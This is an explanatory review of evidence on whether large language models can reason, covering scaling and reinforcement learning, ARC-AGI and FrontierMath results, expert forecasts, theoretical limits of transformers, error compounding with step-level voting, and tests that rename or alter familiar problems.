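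Anderson's own experiment compared the internal activity of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as they reasoned. The larger model's activity was far more compact on legal problems, but the two models' activity was equally compact on mathematics. Anderson concludes that scale affects reasoning differently in different fields. That may be true, but mathematics is where LLMs have since improved most, so this kind of measurement seems a poor way to predict what scaling will achieve.

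### Practice, and time to think

According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research to follow. By then, companies had found ways to use computation beyond training on more text, such as reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought while the model answers.

Reinforcement learning deals with the weakness in the loss calculation above, where the token that depended on a difficult inference contributed almost nothing to the loss. When a program checks the final answer, the reward depends entirely on whether the chain of reasoning reached the right result.

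This partly answers Sutton's complaint that LLMs have no goal and no way to find out what is true. He conceded to Patel that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof. His complaint still applies where there is no quick, reliable way to check an answer. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game. The results, which predate GPT-6 Astra, suggested that AI systems struggle to learn from experience.

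Extra computation has limits too. Laber and colleagues cite studies in which the gains from reinforcement learning diminish or level off, and others in which accuracy falls once a chain of thought passes a certain length. Researchers still disagree over whether one long chain uses computation better than several shorter ones. Longer chains also raise the cost of answering each question, whereas a company pays for training only once.

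Even so, models have improved greatly at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the score rose from 2% to 24% with OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and to 40.7% by the end of 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts it at 94% by September 2026. On Tier 4, the hardest part, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

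Scores like these leave little doubt that models can reason about some very hard problems. They are weaker evidence of reliability elsewhere, because models can be trained against unusually good checks in mathematics. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) expected that model, too, to do best where answers can be verified and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

### Puzzles that nobody can study for

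Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems efficiently. Psychologists distinguish this from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has accumulated. Success at a familiar skill can hide a lack of fluid intelligence. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, explain that efficiency belongs in the definition because a program with unlimited resources could solve any puzzle by trying everything.

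Each puzzle gives only two to six examples of a rule that changes a coloured grid, and no two puzzles share a rule. A programmer therefore cannot write the rules in advance, and a network has far too few examples to learn the rule in the usual way. The puzzles require only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness. People typically spend a little over two minutes on an attempt.

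For years, larger models made little progress on the ARC-AGI tests. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, said in December 2024 that scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. A preview of o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. This was a success for reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, but an inefficient one.

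ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. It dropped the puzzles that brute force could solve, and most of its puzzles combined two or more rules. The released version of o3 scored 3%. The foundation's annual contest requires programs to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

Symbolic search works to some extent without a neural network. Case and Danger's program, which searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, solved 13.33% of the public puzzles using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. But Frieder's agents, in which an LLM writes the candidate programs, scored 87.22%, which suggests that finding good candidates was the harder part.

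### A score of 70% and a score of 100%

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games in which the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. Human testers could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%.

By the summer, OpenAI had traced GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores partly to the surrounding software, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%*. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part.

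In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes keeping the model's reasoning and condensing older material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated about a sixth as much text. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

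ARC Prize has since tested newer models in both ways. In its standard setup, a model can rely only on its own notes. The other, which it calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. Faisal reports the 100% score for GPT-6.2 Astra, and in November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard setup.

| Model | Notes or brief records only | Reasoning preserved |
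|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's test) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The table does not support the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Preserving reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3%, whereas GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with similar help. The comparison is rough because OpenAI ran the earlier test itself, but a difference that large must owe a good deal to the model. Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are real measurements, one taken with its reasoning preserved and the other when it had to rely on notes.

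The adapter also contains no game rules or symbolic solver; it only adds memory. These results therefore show that a model may need other components to do its best, but not that those components must be symbolic. In Frieder's even simpler setup, an open model saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in ordinary files, and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard.

Using more computation while answering seems to make up for some of the missing memory. In ARC Prize's tests on the standard setup, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and cut the cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer moves. With its reasoning preserved, the model scored at least 98.4% at every effort setting from medium upwards, so more effort made almost no difference. It also used fewer moves than the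 median human tester on 96% of the test's levels, which matters because the test was meant to measure efficiency.

ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand of its own. Marcus, who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating but stressed that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. The finding supports his view that symbols are useful for reasoning. But no engineer designed the notation, so it also fits what Sutton called for in his essay, agents that can make discoveries themselves instead of containing the ones we have made.

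### Whose forecasts came true?

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, that the measured improvements did not capture genuine comprehension, and that AI needed hybrid systems. The essay was wrong about what models would be able to do. They now solve nearly all the problems in ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, which were both designed to be hard for AI. The essay was more accurate in warning that impressive models would remain unreliable.

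Marcus was right about some of the optimists. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any individual human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus publicly bet against it in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) rates four of its five settled forecasts as misses, including Musk's. The other three misses were that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, the site selects the loudest predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful.

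Todd's review of the previous 18 months, published in October 2026, covers far more forecasters. Almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, did worst along with the general public, and AI experts also underestimated the pace. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to eighteen would have done well. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models passed that a year early.

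Epoch AI's figures for 2025 show more accurate forecasts. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, although the same group predicted 62% on a test of hacking skills and the result was 82%. Todd thinks many people misread the early scores because small rises look trivial. If scores are doubling at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

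Professional researchers may have made the largest error Todd records. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who forecast such progress, and Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

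In another survey, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025 as part of a panel report on the future of AI research, about three quarters of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. AI researchers badly underestimated progress in mathematics, so they should not have much confidence in their other estimates, including this one. The mathematical results do not prove the respondents wrong, however, because respondents could define general intelligence as they liked, and today's systems combine the approaches of early 2025 with far more reinforcement learning and surrounding software.

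Marcus has a more precise forecast outstanding. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. They expect an ordinary adult to manage four of the tasks:

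- following a new film
- understanding a new novel
- writing accurate short biographies
- learning almost any new video game within hours

Two of the tasks require an expert: writing legal briefs without invented cases and producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check.

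Early in 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the bet's ten tasks. That may be a strict reading, given AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, but that benchmark uses small puzzle games and the bet specifies almost any video game. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

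Even if AI managed the first six tasks and the proofs, Brundage would need one more, and the judges might not count a mathematical proof as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. He could lose the bet because no AI had written a good enough screenplay, even if AI reasoned dependably about mathematics, law and code.

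## Can a transformer carry out long chains of reasoning in principle?

Past forecasts cannot settle whether LLMs will run into a limit that no amount of training removes. LeCun thinks they will, partly for two mathematical reasons. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) objected that an LLM takes a constant number of computational steps between input and output, which would limit what it can compute at all, and that its errors accumulate as its answers get longer, which would make it less reliable.

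### What a fixed number of layers can do

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel. A longer question gives every layer more work but adds no layers. If the model has to answer immediately, it can therefore take only a limited number of sequential steps, however long the question is.

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, compare such a model to a circuit made of simple gates. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that these circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input length n grows, and their total number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Kolaitis and Sengupta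 (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that a small circuit of this kind can simulate each part of a transformer layer. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits keeps the depth constant, so a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC0.

TC0 includes some problems that look sequential. Suppose a text describes someone flipping a light switch hundreds of times, and the question is whether the light ends up on. The order of the flips makes no difference, so a circuit can count them all at once and check whether the total is odd.

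In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) describe a task in which order does matter. Five balls lie in a row, and the text lists a series of swaps: balls 1 and 3, then balls 3 and 5, then balls 2 and 4, and so on. The task is to work out where ball 5 ends up. Complexity theorists believe that no constant-depth circuit can do this for lists of every length. Following chess moves, running computer code and tracking who has what in a story can all involve the same problem. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), every other tracking task in the same family can be converted into one about rearranging five or more objects.

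Nobody has proved that the task lies outside TC0. Merrill and colleagues note that nobody has proved this for any problem solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Such problems include roughly everything a computer can solve in a reasonable time. The question was still open when Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey in August 2026.

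The limit also concerns lists that can grow indefinitely. A transformer with enough layers can handle a list of any particular length. It could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But training may not produce such a method. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers with a fixed number of layers on a task of this kind, and the transformers did not learn it. A single-layer recurrent network, which updates a stored state after every token, did learn it.

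### What written steps add

A chain of thought removes the constraint, because the network runs again for every token it writes and can read what it has already written. In the ball problem, the model can write out the whole row after each swap. Each new row then depends only on the previous row and the next swap, so each step is easy however long the list of swaps is.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this helps. The table combines their results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

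| Intermediate text, for a question of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n (about 10 tokens if n is 1,000) | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | The ball problem, and any other task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
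| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The proofs show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer records each move of the head and each symbol written in the text it generates. To read the tape, it adds up the past moves to find the head's current position, then looks up the symbol last written there. Each step of the machine takes one token.

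So LeCun's objection about constant computation applies to models that answer at once, but not to models that reason in writing.

The proofs rest on some idealisations. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that attention, the mechanism by which one token draws on others, gives equal weight to a chosen set of earlier tokens and none to the rest. They slightly generalise the way a transformer rescales its internal numbers, and they let the precision of those numbers grow with the logarithm of the text's length. They also let the text be as long as necessary, whereas real models have a maximum length. The assumption about attention may matter least, since Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary attention also suffices if the number of steps is unlimited. The number of steps required is a bigger obstacle. For a question of 1,000 tokens, n² steps means generating a million tokens, and Merrill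 and Sabharwal doubt that running a large model for so many steps is practical.

The TC0 limit applies to every transformer that meets the assumptions, however it was trained, but the positive results show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never produce them.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to look up a series of numbers and add them. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably handle more than six numbers. A network can in theory do this addition in parallel, so the failure came from what training had produced rather than from a theoretical limit.

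### Do errors doom long answers?

LeCun's other objection would apply even to a model that knew the right method. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The same formula applies to steps of reasoning. If each step is 99.9% accurate, a chain of 1,000 steps is fully correct about 37% of the time, and a chain of 10,000 steps about 0.005% of the time. LeCun says in his slides that this problem can't be fixed "without a major redesign". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he still described LLMs as doomed in September 2025.

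Sinha and colleagues point out that the same formula has an encouraging side. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with an overall success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, the feasible task length H is about 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely change the score on an ordinary test, but it makes H ten times longer. The model will always probably fail at some length, but better training can keep increasing that length.

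The formula also assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error, according to Miranda's *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026). LeCun himself described independence as a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

The error rate is unlikely to be constant, because many tokens are nearly impossible to get wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) distinguishes a small number of key tokens, where the answer can go wrong, from the rest, which grammar and context largely determine. Suppose that 50 tokens out of 1,000 are key, each with a 1% chance of error, and that the others are almost never wrong. The whole answer is then correct about 60% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens carried the same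 1% risk. This helps with an essay or a proof full of routine phrases, but much less with adding up a long list, where a mistake in any number can make the total wrong.

Recovering from errors makes a larger difference. Miranda suggests modelling an answer as moving between two states, on track and off track. If a model has a 0.1% chance of going off track at each step, and a 10% chance of getting back on track at each step after that, it will be on track about 99% of the time however long it continues. Reasoning models revise their chains of thought, and a wrong intermediate line does no harm if the final answer is right. But the model has to detect the mistake and be able to undo it, which may be impossible if, for example, an agent has deleted the wrong file.

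An outside verifier, such as a proof checker, can detect a faulty step so that the model can go back and try again. LeCun now allows for this kind of system. In a conversation published as *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss systems in which an LLM produces many candidate answers and another network picks the best. LeCun calls this a form of reasoning through search and says such systems are "no longer pure LLMs". Limiting his claim to pure LLMs makes it easier to defend, but the claim then covers fewer of the systems people use.

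### What happens when models follow a long plan

LeCun's slides cite *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Dziri and colleagues that became a standard reference for the view that transformers struggle with many-step problems. One of its tasks was multiplication. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 single-digit products, plus carrying and adding, and many of these steps depend on earlier ones. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse as the chain of dependent steps got longer. GPT-4 is now an old model, but people still disagree about how to interpret such failures.

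When a model fails at a long, repetitive task such as arithmetic, it may lack the right method or it may slip while applying it. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, favour the second explanation. They argue that small errors in attention build up until they cross a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some deviations. The fit doesn't rule out other explanations, but it shows that accuracy can collapse on long problems without a sudden loss of reasoning ability.

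Sinha and colleagues separated the two possibilities by giving models the method. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, and later turns were no harder. Yet without a chain of thought, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake.

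Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen proportion of wrong totals. They scored each new turn by whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate after a long record without errors, but they also did worse when it contained errors. A network trained to continue text in the most likely way may treat a series of mistakes as a pattern to continue.

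The errors were therefore dependent, as LeCun's critics say, but for these models the dependence made results worse than his formula predicts. Reasoning models, by contrast, kept a stable accuracy even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards success instead of plausible continuation, and that reasoning models work out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

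The researchers then measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors compound as in LeCun's formula, GPT-5 made about one error in every 10,000 steps. All of these models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of today's limit.

Some evidence also supports LeCun. The exponential decline that Laber and colleagues measured in smaller reasoning models has roughly the shape his formula predicts. They found it in four tasks, including checking whether brackets match and whether a string contains an even number of ones. The decline occurred even though the models could revise their work as they went.

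### Voting on every step

Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts by repeating the work and comparing the results. The same idea works for LLMs. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, so that it completes 1,000 steps without error only 0.004% of the time. Now run it three times on each step and take the majority answer. The probability that at least two of the three runs are right is

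0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997

Raising this to the power of 1,000 gives about 74%. Five votes per step would give about 99%.

The calculation assumes that the runs fail independently. If a step is worded misleadingly, or the model has learned something false, every run may make the same mistake. If this happens on one step in 1,000, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is at most 37%, however many votes are taken. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, extra votes make a wrong result more likely.

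Majority voting across runs is far less efficient when it compares whole sequences than when it compares single steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step sequence correctly only 37% of the time, and the runs that fail will mostly fail in different places. This inefficiency may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn.

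In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting at every step on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that Apple researchers had recently used to argue that reasoning models break down on longer problems. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. A larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575.

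Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Every call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new positions. The surrounding software repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

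1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, but errors in individual answers were not fully independent. A few steps were much more error-prone than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had noticed that when a model's reasoning goes wrong, it tends to write too much or use the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The software therefore discarded long or badly formatted answers instead of repairing them, which reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were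 both wrong.

This shows that a persistent error rate doesn't necessarily prevent a system built on an LLM from completing very long tasks. It doesn't show that an LLM can complete them alone, since the software stored the positions and counted the votes. But the software didn't check moves against the puzzle's rules, so it was neither a symbolic solver nor a verifier in the usual sense.

The experiment is also narrower than "a million steps of reasoning" suggests, because the researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. A short conventional program can solve the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues call carrying out a given strategy execution, as opposed to insight. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers when the LLM also divides up the task, but they leave open whether some important problems cannot be split this way. Tasks such as designing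 a bridge or diagnosing a patient do not come with a list of small steps that each have one right answer.

### Does learning from data rule out perfect logic?

Dong, Jamnik and Liò make a stronger claim than LeCun's in *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (June 2026). They argue that more data and training can never produce fully dependable logical reasoning, and they favour a kind of neural network that reasons by arranging spheres in space and needs no training data.

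They study syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, such as "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". There are 256 forms, of which 24 are valid. By their definition, a network reaches the "symbolic level" if it correctly identifies every valid inference and constructs a counterexample to every invalid one, even for inputs unlike its training data, so 99.99% accuracy would not be enough.

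They offer two arguments, neither of which is a formal proof. One is that the premises above support both "all A are C" and the weaker "some A are C", but a language model cannot give both conclusions a probability of 100% because its probabilities for the next word must add up to 100%. This limits how a model can complete a single sentence, but it can still judge each conclusion separately and answer "valid" both times, which is much closer to how the researchers tested GPT-5.

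The other argument is that training a network to go straight from premises to conclusions gives it conflicting goals. Recognising objects often requires filling in missing parts, whereas logic forbids adding anything to the premises. The researchers demonstrate this with Euler Net, a network that reads premises from pictures of coloured circles. Given two pictures that each contained only a green circle, it concluded that the blue circle contained the red one. Training it to reject such pictures led to new mistakes with half-circles, and they argue that this cycle of corrections and new mistakes would never end. The example shows a weakness in Euler Net but does not prove that every trained network must have it.

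The claim also cannot be true of what transformers can represent. There are only 256 forms, so a lookup table could sort the valid ones from the invalid, and Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers can carry out much more complicated procedures. Whether training finds a procedure that works for every wording is an empirical question.

Dong and colleagues tested GPT-5 on all 256 forms in four wordings, from ordinary words to random strings of letters. Its verdicts were correct 98% to 100% of the time, but both the verdict and the explanation were correct only 90% to 93% of the time. With random strings, all 256 verdicts were right, but 25 of the explanations were wrong. They conclude that training cannot fix this, because learning stops once accuracy reaches 100%. That would be true if training rewarded only the verdict, but developers can also reward correct explanations or have a program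 check each step.

The paper's more modest claim, that a perfect score on a finite test does not guarantee correct answers on every input, holds up better. The 25 faulty explanations show that a perfect score can also hide mistakes on the test itself.

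## What happens when familiar problems are changed or made longer?

A model can get a perfect score by learning a method or by memorising the answers. One way to tell which is to change the problem in ways that don't affect the method needed. Someone who can work out the price of six apples can also work out the price of nine pears, and can ignore an added remark that the shop closes at noon, but someone who has only memorised the answer about apples may fail after either change.

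A person may also fail a changed problem because they slipped while using a method they know, or because the change made the question harder or less clear. Most disputes about these tests are over which explanation is right.

Changed problems also help researchers deal with data contamination, which occurs when a model's training text includes test questions or close copies of them. Popular tests are widely available online, so a model may have seen the answers.

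### New numbers and small kiwis

GSM8K is a widely used collection of over 8,000 grade-school maths problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with placeholders for names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on them.

One template is about the price of a phone call. A minute costs $0.60 for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version cuts the price again, to $0.30 a minute, after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off any bill over $10, which leaves $18. Accuracy fell as the researchers added such clauses, and it also varied when they changed only names and numbers. Gemma2-9B, a small model, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst.

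That gap is less remarkable than it sounds, because a model with an 80% chance of getting each question right would typically score anywhere from about 71% to 89% across 50 such sets by luck alone. Chance less easily explains why 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, which suggests contamination. But the difference was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time.

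The researchers then added remarks that sounded relevant but were not. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks cut one small model's accuracy by over 65% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 63.0%. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question, without the remark, mostly did not help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

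*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. Accuracy fell about as much as before. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose remark might reasonably affect the answer. One of these remarks said that three of a basketball player's three-point shots had later turned out to be two-pointers, which could change the total. On the remaining 117 questions, scores fell by at most two points, which could be due to chance. This was true even of the GPT-4o version that was current in 2024, so ambiguous wording may explain much of the original result too.

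If the same remarks confuse both GPT-5.5 and the other models, the filter will remove exactly the questions that reveal the problem. When Claude Opus was used as a second judge, it kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drop still disappeared, but it would take human judges to rule out shared confusion among the models. Ambiguity also doesn't fully excuse the answer of 185, since small kiwis still count towards the total. The best defence of that answer is that people rarely mention a detail in a maths problem unless it matters.

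### Alice's brothers again

In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) gave models four versions of the riddle about Alice's siblings. The versions differed only in their numbers, and the answer is always the number of Alice's sisters plus one. They ran each version at least 30 times with each of three sets of instructions.

GPT-4o did best, with 65% of its answers correct, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 43%. Most models scored below 20%. These averages include trials in which the models were told to answer without reasoning first. But even when asked to think carefully, GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had one brother and four sisters.

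When asked other questions about the same family, nearly all the models could say how many siblings Alice had, how many brothers her sister had, and how many girls there were in total. The last question has the same answer as the riddle. So the models could add and could count Alice as a girl, but they often failed to include her among her brother's sisters. Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised scores, although the word "she" in the question had already made this clear.

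Nezhurina and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning was fragile, not that the models could not reason. This fits their results better than saying that the models can or can't reason. When the larger models gave a correct answer, the steps leading to it were usually correct as well.

Reasoning models improved on this without fully solving it. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested distilled reasoning models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a stronger model's chains of thought. Those with about 32 billion parameters did much better on Alice problems than the largest ordinary LLMs, but their accuracy still varied widely between versions of a related problem about friends that shared the same structure.

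The riddle has also become less useful as a test because it is now famous, and a model could have learned "sisters plus one" from articles about how LLMs get it wrong. Any published test eventually has this weakness, which is a good reason to generate new problems each time.

### Planning with the names changed

Kambhampati and his colleagues made a stricter change to Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to put A on B. The plan is to unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A and stack it on B.

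The researchers also wrote a version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which "unstack" became "feast", "put down" became "succumb", "pick up" became "attack" and "stack" became "overcome". The model still received the full rules for when each action was possible and what it changed, so the correct plan was the same except for the action names: feast C from A, succumb C, attack A, overcome A from B. A symbolic planner is unaffected because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

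LLMs did much worse after the change. In 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati reported that the best ordinary LLM they tested solved 62.6% of the Blocksworld problems, but that none solved even 5% of the Mystery versions. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery versions. Reinforcement learning had evidently helped a great deal, but changing the names still lowered o1-preview's score.

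Those problems were small, with at most five blocks and solutions of at most 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new and much harder tasks in eight fields, including Blocksworld, elevator control and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Some had up to 477 blocks or required over 1,000 steps. For a second test, they replaced every name with a random string. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

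| Solver | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a symbolic planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is remarkable because Scorpion Maidu won its category at the 2023 International Planning Competition. The effect of renaming has also shrunk with each stronger model, from a total loss for GPT-4.1 to a loss of about 6% for Gemini.

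Contamination explains little of Gemini's success. Its chain of thought shows that it often recognised four of the eight fields behind the random strings, for instance identifying Sokoban from its grid and pushing rule. It never recognised the other four. If its success depended mainly on recognition, renaming should have hurt it much more in those four, but the number of solved tasks fell by seven in each group.

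The symbolic planner still has two advantages. It ran on a single processor core, usually for seconds, whereas the LLMs needed large clusters of specialised chips. When it fails, it returns no plan, while an LLM may return a plan that doesn't work. Corrêa and colleagues could discard bad plans because they had a program to check them.

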